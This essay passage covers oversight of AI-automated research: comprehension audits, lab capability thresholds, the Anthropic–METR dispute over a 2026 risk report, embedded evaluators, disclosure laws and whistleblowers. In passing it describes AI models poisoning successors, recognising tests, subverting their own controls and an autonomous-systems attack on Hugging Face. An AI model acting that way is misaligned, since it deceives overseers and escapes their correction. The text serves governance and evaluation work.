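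A conditional pass would come with a deadline for fixing the gap. After a failure, the team would have to stop developing the contribution, and the company couldn't release any system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors verified the fix. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. If a departed colleague's work is important and the team wants to keep building on it, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the team two months to regain the lost knowledge. This would apply to the filter whose hundreds of rules nobody can explain.

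A team that disagrees can appeal to a review board, which may meet with both sides or order a new audit. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that the team can't use an appeal to get more time to study. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

The audit is easier on individuals than Lin and colleagues' threshold, which requires whoever signs off on a piece of work to be able to explain the reasoning behind it. A team could pass the audit with its knowledge spread over several people, even if the manager who approved the work understood little of it. The audit is harder on companies because it specifies in advance what must stop, whereas *Position* leaves each institution to decide what happens when someone falls short. A company could reasonably want both, with the stricter personal standard for anyone who approves a large training run.

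### How many audits, and at what cost

The calculation is the same as for sampling unread code. If a share *p* of contributions would fail and auditors choose *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, 22 audits have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). If 25% would fail, nine audits are enough. A lab that produces thousands of contributions needs about as many audits as one that produces hundreds.

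The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognise only half, a 10% failure rate looks like 5%, and 22 audits have only a 68% chance of finding a failure. If warning signs lead auditors to contributions that are twice as likely to fail, 11 audits are enough. Auditors still need a random sample to estimate how common failures are, because a sample chosen for its warning signs will overstate the failure rate.

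Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits. Two outside auditors would work full-time for about three months and conduct roughly two audits a week. The estimated total is about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of training the auditors and giving them access. Each audit would take about 45 auditor-hours but fewer than seven staff-hours, mostly for four people to attend a 90-minute meeting. The lab would give up little staff time, but finding auditors may be harder, since they need to know as much as the researchers they question and few organisations outside the labs have such people.

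The pilot would have no power to stop work, and its main purpose would be to see whether the method works. One test is whether two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90% of the time. This test is weaker than it sounds, because two auditors who each pass 95% of what they grade would agree about 90% of the time even if they assigned failures at random.

Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that if the pilot finds few gaps, it can't show whether the staff understand their work or the audit misses gaps in their understanding. A lab could get some evidence by asking a few engineers to present a project they had first read about that morning. If the auditors pass these engineers, then passing the audit is only weak evidence that someone understands their work.

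### Objections to the audits

People might cram by studying their own code as soon as they hear about the meeting, or they might secretly use AI to answer. The short notice and follow-up questions are meant to prevent cramming, and auditors can fail a team they catch using AI. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Those were paid volunteers working online, though, and cheating face to face is harder. Cramming also does some good, since a team that has read its code is better able to oversee it. But if teams read only what auditors are about to examine, auditors will overestimate how well the lab understands everything else.

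Scapegoating is a more serious danger for staff. A company could push its engineers to use agents for everything and then blame them for not understanding the results. Bodkin and colleagues would make understanding a collective responsibility, have managers repair any gaps, and bar the findings from affecting performance reviews. They also hope that the prospect of an audit will make people check more carefully, an idea with some experimental support. These rules would help, although colleagues could still notice whose answer held up a release. The rules would protect staff better if the report also recorded how much time the company had given the team to read its agents' work.

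The auditors might also be too close to the company to fail it. An internal auditor can come under pressure before a planned release, and an outside one may depend on the company for income or future access. Bodkin and colleagues recommend outside auditors the company can't choose, rotation between teams, and a board that checks the auditors' work. They concede that an auditor might not be able to report a failure freely, because there are so few leading labs and access is still mostly voluntary.

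## Deciding when to slow down or stop

A failed comprehension audit would stop one piece of work. A developer also needs a rule for when to stop something larger, such as a training run or all of its agents, and should set that rule before anyone knows whose project it would affect. The rule has to specify what the developer will measure, the level that triggers action, who decides, what stops, and what would let the work resume.

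The twelve-person lab could base such a rule on its random sample of unread code. Each month it reads 45 of the changes that agents merged without human review. If three or more contain a serious fault, agents lose permission to merge unread code, and no large run may start until the lab has found the cause and read a clean second sample. If 1% of changes are faulty, which the lab considers tolerable, the rule stops work in about one month out of 100. If 5% are faulty, the chance of a stop is about 39% in any month and 78% within three months. Lowering the trigger to two faulty changes would raise that monthly chance to 67%, but the lab would then stop unnecessarily about once a year when only 1% of changes are faulty.

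The lab can learn little from a sample of code about whether staff understand their experiments, so it would want other triggers too, such as two failed audits in a quarter. It should also write the trigger levels down early, because a head of research who learns of three faults when a large run is a week away can easily find reasons to discount them.

### What three companies have promised

The leading AI developers have published rules for when to slow down or stop. These rules set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability or research speed at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or pause.

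Anthropic's threshold is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it last revised in July 2026. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when two conditions hold. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to growth in compute or some other input.

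OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or model improvements that each amount to a new generation and take a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months.

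The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two thresholds for automated AI research and development. The first is reached when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The second is reached when AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
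|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Pace of progress, past or expected | Help to researchers; then full automation or a fivefold pace | Pace of progress; then full automation of a team |
| Who decides | The company | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | The company's own governance bodies |
| What follows | Additional safeguards | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

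If AI made a company's progress 2.5 times as fast as before, the company would cross the threshold in Anthropic's rule. A model generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take eight, but OpenAI's Critical level requires four. Google DeepMind's rule contains no number, so its managers would have to decide whether a 2.5-fold speedup is "substantial".

These thresholds track how much oversight is needed, since faster research produces more work to check, but none of them measures whether oversight has kept up. A company could stay below all of them even if its reviewers had stopped reading code, and crossing them doesn't mean that a company's reviewers are doing poor work.

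In all three cases the company also judges itself. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so for the August report.

### Anthropic's August risk report

The first dispute over such a promise arose from Anthropic's regular reports on the risks of its models. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR disagreed with the reasoning, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

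Anthropic then rewrote the threshold and published its next assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), in August. SiliconANGLE quotes the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic said it had not reached this point and rated the risk from automated research as low, but it was less confident than before. According to Benzinga, Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests no longer measured improvement.

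METR responded on 5 November with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by that date.

Both judgements can be right, because the risk from the July models depends on their capabilities and the safeguards around them, while the threshold depends on how quickly better models are arriving. An early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. A missed threshold would therefore be a failure despite the low risk rating, though it would not prove that anyone was in danger in July.

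The disagreement over the threshold is more about how to compare the facts with the promise than about the facts themselves. METR's estimate of about two matches the promised level, and its range extends well above and below it. On a strict reading, the 1.9 from the public benchmark data misses that level, but the uncertainty in the estimate is many times larger than the shortfall.

The comparison also depends on the baseline for "twice as fast". Anthropic's August statement compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. The July policy compares current speed with past speed, and requires only that AI plausibly explains the difference. If research became twice as fast and most, but not all, of the increase was due to AI, Anthropic could truthfully deny that AI had doubled its speed and still have crossed the policy's threshold.

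The threshold also depends on the choice of baseline. The earlier trend on Anthropic's index was about 15 points a year, and doubling it gives a threshold of 30. But the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate of the earlier period, not the average. If someone identified a stretch of progress at 18 points a year and counted it as sustained, the threshold would rise to 36.

A threshold also leaves much of the decision to whoever applies it if it doesn't specify how confident a company must be that it has been crossed. Suppose the threshold is a twofold speed-up, and a company's estimate of its own speed-up is about as uncertain as METR's, with an 80% chance that the truth is within a factor of 1.5 either way. If the company announces a doubling only when it is 95% sure of one, its best estimate has to reach about 3.4 first. If it acts on a 10% chance of a doubling, an estimate of 1.3 is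 enough.

More data might not have settled the matter. METR said much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### From "not yet" to "met"

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra judged METR's findings against the July policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the company's next two documents, which seemed to conflict. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended its prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future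 models.

As Zinner points out, one document is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading, so both can be true. The comparison with August is more awkward, because the July policy already covered expected progress and Anthropic could have made a forward-looking determination in August if it had expected a doubling.

Anthropic may not have expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected one either, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Specialists with no product to sell made the same mistake, so honest uncertainty is a good explanation for Anthropic's August answer. But the error also suited Anthropic's interests, and readers of the public report could not tell whether it came from uncertainty or self-interest.

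If METR's suspicion about July is correct, the announcement came 118 days late. In that time, a company moving at twice its old pace would make progress that used to take nearly eight months. The threshold is meant to detect this kind of acceleration, which also makes a delay in recognising it matter more.

### Doubts about red lines

Researchers disagreed about fixed limits well before this dispute. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Even so, the group split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, though almost all favoured transparency-based measures. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than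 researchers at the frontier companies.

A sample of 25 can't show how common these views are, and the interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured. The interviews do show that people can take the danger seriously and still doubt that a line is the right tool. Anthropic's case gives some support to that doubt, because its line depends on a quantity that nobody can yet measure to within 30%.

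The case also shows that a promise to act at a threshold, even a vague one, is harder to ignore than published data alone. If Anthropic had only published its data, outsiders could have argued indefinitely about the speed of its research. Because the company had promised to act at a particular level, METR could ask whether it had kept its word, and Anthropic had to answer. A vague threshold is still easier to evade than a precise one.

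### The delayed run and the 14-day wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for slowing down before his company declared the threshold met. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November he announced what Anthropic itself would do.

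Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to an explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

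Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of the effect on Anthropic, which may release its next model six weeks late and lose customers.

The delay probably does little to slow AI progress as a whole, because other companies carry on. Anthropic also postponed only pretraining, so its researchers can keep developing ideas, and the January run may benefit from some that would have come too late for November. The delay could still be worthwhile if the extra weeks make the weights harder to steal or the model better behaved, which are the reasons Anthropic gave. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay.

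The second measure addresses recursive self-improvement. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. In the filter project, the newest model could not write the filter or judge the pages for two weeks. Anthropic describes this measure as an experiment. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that Amodei would like the law to require a period of 60 to 90 days.

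Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow to 85 when the only sensible choice is to stop. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level. In that case, the waits would total 84 days.

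Even 84 days is an overestimate, because research continues with the previous model during the wait. If each new model makes research 1.3 times as fast as the one before, a wait of *d* days delays progress by *d*(1 − 1/1.3) days, or about 23% of the wait.

| Wait after each model | Progress lost per model | Progress lost over six models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 19 days |
| 60 days | 14 days | 83 days |
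| 90 days | 21 days | 125 days |

Waiting before using a new model slows research most when that model is much better than the last, which is a sensible property for a limit on the pace of research.

Its main value may instead be in giving people time to test a model before it influences its successor, but 14 days is short for that. METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment at Anthropic. That assessment measured research speed rather than testing one model, but it suggests that a thorough outside evaluator could do little in two weeks. For work on that scale, 60 to 90 days would be about right.

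The wording also leaves Anthropic to decide which models advance the frontier and which research is "aimed at" capabilities. A better data filter might both remove dangerous material and raise coding scores, so it could count as either safety or capabilities work.

### Limits for everyone

Voluntary measures bind only the company that adopts them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and impose a broader duty to pace development. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also called for guardrails.

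A legal version of the 14-day wait would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to know which model each researcher had used and for what. Limits on computing power are easier to check, because large clusters of chips need buildings and a lot of electricity.

How much a compute limit would slow research depends on what the limit covers. In Cotra's simple model, experimental compute matters as much as labour, so cutting it to a quarter would halve the pace of algorithmic progress. If AI has already multiplied research labour by nine, a government would have to cut experimental compute to a ninth just to return algorithmic progress to its old pace. Companies would fight such severe cuts.

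A cap on the size of single training runs would be less disruptive but would become less effective as algorithms improved. If better algorithms made training four times as efficient, a run at the limit would produce a model that once needed four times as much compute. The government would have to keep lowering the cap, and would need good measurements of algorithmic progress to know by how much.

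The strongest option is for all the leading developers to stop together while others verify that they have stopped. In June, Anthropic said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that society and alignment research could catch up. *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, a Chinese news report by 龙, quotes Anthropic as saying that such a pause would be hard to police because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many ordinary uses, and whoever secretly continues may take the lead.

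Even imperfect verification could change that incentive. If inspectors took five months to discover a secret run, the cheater could gain five months on its rivals, but if they discovered it within a month, it would gain only that month and lose its partners' cooperation. Inspectors would need to detect cheating quickly enough that the head start isn't worth the consequences. Nobody has shown that they could do this across countries, and small experiments would be harder to detect than large runs.

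### The competition argument

The standard objection to slowing down is that someone less careful will take the lead. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a pause as asking companies to give up money while trusting competitors, including Chinese ones, to do the same. Amodei accepts much of this. He considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible.

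This is a good argument against one company stopping for long on its own. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay gives up almost half its lead. But a rule that binds all American developers would leave their order unchanged, so the argument then depends on competition from China. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is that large and Chinese developers keep their present pace, American companies could together delay by six weeks between four and eight times before losing it. The argument therefore limits how long a slowdown can last without China but does not rule one out, and it is a reason to negotiate with China during that time.

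Others distrust the people making the argument. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic reportedly filed for a stock-market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before its June call for a pause. A pause that kept companies in their current positions would benefit one near the top. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the leading company set the pace. He argues that regulation can change what companies find profitable, so others don't have to accept the race as inevitable.

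A company's self-interest is poor evidence about whether a rule it proposes would work. Karpf's objection is stronger against Anthropic's voluntary measures, because Anthropic chose the 14 days and can drop them whenever a competitor gets too close.

Governments have so far asked for human control in general terms. In November, the British prime minister called for a shared principle that people must always keep control of AI, but this principle does not specify who would decide that they had lost it. The White House has established a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. Evaluators inside a company could report that it had passed its own threshold, but under the current frameworks the company would still decide how to respond.

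## Giving outsiders access and protecting staff who speak up

When a developer judges whether it has passed its own threshold, someone else has to be able to check that judgment. Until recently, outside testers often saw only a finished model, shortly before its release. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Their access varies a good deal, and both companies keep some control over what the evaluators can tell the public.

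### Why a finished model is not enough

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that external testers need to work inside AI companies. It argues that a misaligned model can do harm while its developer is using it internally, for example by poisoning its successor, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Someone who tests only the finished model can't see whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. Evaluation awareness also makes the results of such tests harder to trust. Apollo adds that final testing could not have caught the problem behind this summer's attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

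### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic moved first, announcing employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. The six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

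A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with its own subject. The table compares the positions of two of them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models subvert the controls on themselves or their successors | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
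| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models with raw chains of thought; selected tests; many old transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Some redactions, no veto | Redactions; limits on using what staff say | Redactions; no results about internal-only models |

The other two are METR, which will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

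Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each member of the team in advance. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

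For automated research, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter most, because those models are the most likely to be building the next generation before anyone outside knows about them. If OpenAI had used an unreleased model to sort the web pages in the filter project, Transluce could have discovered that the model favoured programs that recognise tests and told the committee, but not the public. A broader assessment is due to follow in early 2027, but the two sides have not yet settled its terms.

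Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a training run had restarted with the wrong setting, Apollo would have to find the restart in the records or ask OpenAI to formally confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the conditions of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

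These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

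The Slack objection is a good one, because evaluators who must request records one by one can ask only for those they know about. A message such as "odd, the baseline restarted last night" is useful because nobody outside would think to request it. Full access would also expose a lot of private conversation, so a company might reasonably restrict which channels evaluators can search, but none of the four evaluators can search any.

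### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic is the most detailed case so far. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting before Anthropic announced the broader arrangement, and took about 27 person-weeks of staff time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

The data included internal training metrics and employee surveys as well as benchmark scores, and METR could ask in interviews what the numbers meant. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) highlights one especially useful kind of record, the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. These dates put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

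METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly be more than twofold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

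METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have helped show whether the company was putting its gains from automation into oversight or into making models more capable.

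METR explains that most of its best evidence is missing from the published assessment because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose both that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

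### What a reader can conclude

The assessment gives METR's conclusions and roughly what kinds of evidence it had, but readers can't check how METR got from the evidence to the conclusions, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

Suppose the public evidence makes a reader 60% confident of some claim, and an evaluator who has seen the private evidence then endorses it. If the evaluator would endorse a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time, the reader's odds rise from 1.5 to

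1.5 × 0.9/0.3 = 4.5,

which is a confidence of about 82%. But if the company chooses which records to hand over, the evaluator might endorse a false claim 60% of the time. The odds then rise only to 2.25, or about 69%. When the company has redacted the evidence, the reader can't easily tell which of these situations applies.

It helps to ask whether the host would have wanted the finding. A company that selects records to look good is unlikely to choose ones that make an evaluator doubt its public statements. Readers therefore need to trust Anthropic less to accept METR's suspicion that the company had already crossed its threshold in July than to accept METR's agreement that the risk was low. This test is imperfect, because Amodei had been warning since September that AI was speeding up the research, and finding an acceleration supported him.

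Trust also depends on the evaluator's independence. METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. METR is funded by donations, but several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have given it access and tokens.

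Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close socially to those at AI companies to meet the standard for an accountant's audit, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

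METR answered part of Gyges's September criticism in its November reports by publicly disagreeing with its host on a question that mattered to investors. The point about authority remains unanswered, because when Anthropic dropped the check on computing power, METR could only report the change, whereas a bank supervisor could have insisted that Anthropic keep the check.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. By these descriptions, METR's eleven weeks of work sit towards the lower end, because the work was time-limited and relied on records and interviews that Anthropic supplied. Permanent evaluators would make the checking more continuous,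 but making it resistant to deception also requires some way to confirm that the records are complete, such as comparing the training runs a company lists with the computing power it used.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have real reasons to withhold information. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that other labs could learn from the details how to go faster.

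That last argument should concern people who want AI development to slow down. If Anthropic found a way to train models with a quarter of the computing power, publishing it would speed up every competitor. But Anthropic decides what to redact for this reason, and readers can't tell whether a redacted paragraph describes a training method or something embarrassing to the company.

The argument is also much stronger for a training recipe, from which a rival could learn a lot, than for figures about oversight. A rival could learn very little from the share of unread code changes that turned out to contain serious faults, or from how many of its own approval gates a company skipped last quarter. Overseers need these figures most, and companies could publish them with little commercial harm.

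Evaluators have to keep secrets too. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer colleagues who can check the work.

A company that doesn't publish everything could let an outside party rule on disputed redactions. It could also agree to release redacted evidence after a year or two, when rivals have probably found the same methods. Giving a board committee an unredacted report, as in Transluce's pilot, helps if the committee is willing to act on it, but the committee's members still belong to the organisation under review. Confidential reporting to a government avoids that problem, and the law now requires some of this reporting.

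### What companies must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risks from using their models internally, such as a model getting around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that internal risk, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through California's public-records law.

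The act therefore covers automated research, which most rules do not. But it defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also largely lets developers decide what the summaries contain. A lab whose engineers had stopped reading the code their agents wrote would have to mention this only if the lab itself linked it to a catastrophic risk.

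SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require actual harm, but a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls can count without it, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The training errors that exposed models' chains of thought to scoring would probably not have qualified, even though the effects of such mistakes can pass into later models.

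Other states have followed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois passed its own act in 2026.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks, and, in many cases, to bring in independent evaluators. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these models since August 2026. However, the Act mainly governs models that a company places on the European market. It may not cover a model used only for research inside a Californian lab, even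 if that model helps build one that Europeans will use.

### Staff who speak up

These reports all depend on an insider noticing a problem and being willing to mention it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

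The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, they wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. A company needs to be able to enforce such rules, or it couldn't safely give evaluators access.

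The effect on other employees does not depend much on who was right. An engineer who notices that a training run restarted with the wrong setting weighs the modest benefit to the company of reporting it against a small chance of losing their job. Saying nothing is the sensible choice if nobody can tell which conversations with an evaluator are permitted.

OpenAI's pilot makes the rules clearer but also stricter. Employees on the approved list know they may talk to Apollo, the evaluator. But if anyone else approaches Apollo, NPR reports, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That might protect these employees from breaking a rule by accident, but they would have no private way to raise a complaint about management with Apollo. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the pilot's conditions unacceptable.

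The law offers some protection. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against staff for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. New York's act leaves whistleblower protection to the state's ordinary employment law.

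California's whistleblower protection has two gaps that matter for automated research. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover the engineer who runs the data filter and is the first to notice a problem. It also protects only reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. Reports to an outside evaluator such as METR are not covered, even if the evaluator works in the company's offices. Other employment laws may help in particular cases, but a company could close the second gap itself by promising in its agreements with evaluators not to punish staff for answering their questions in good faith.

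## Whether openness and accountability make systems more robust

Outside evaluators and protections for staff take up a company's time and reduce its secrecy, so it matters whether they make its research more robust. A process is robust here if few faults go undetected and people quickly correct the ones they find. Openness means that others can look at the work, and accountability means that someone has to answer for it. A company can have one without the other. For example, a programmer can publish code and ignore every bug report, and an engineer can answer to a strict manager for code that no outsider sees.

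Openness mainly shortens the time it takes to find a fault, and accountability the time it takes to fix one. Suppose people have a 5% chance each month of finding a given fault in a lab's code, and the lab then takes ten months to repair it because nobody is responsible for doing so. The average fault lasts 20 + 10 = 30 months. If the lab opens its code and the monthly chance rises to 20%, the average falls to 5 + 10 = 15 months. If it keeps the code closed but makes someone answer for repairs, which then take half a month, the average is 20.5 months. Doing both brings it down to 5.5. (Accountability may also make people look harder, which would add to its effect.)

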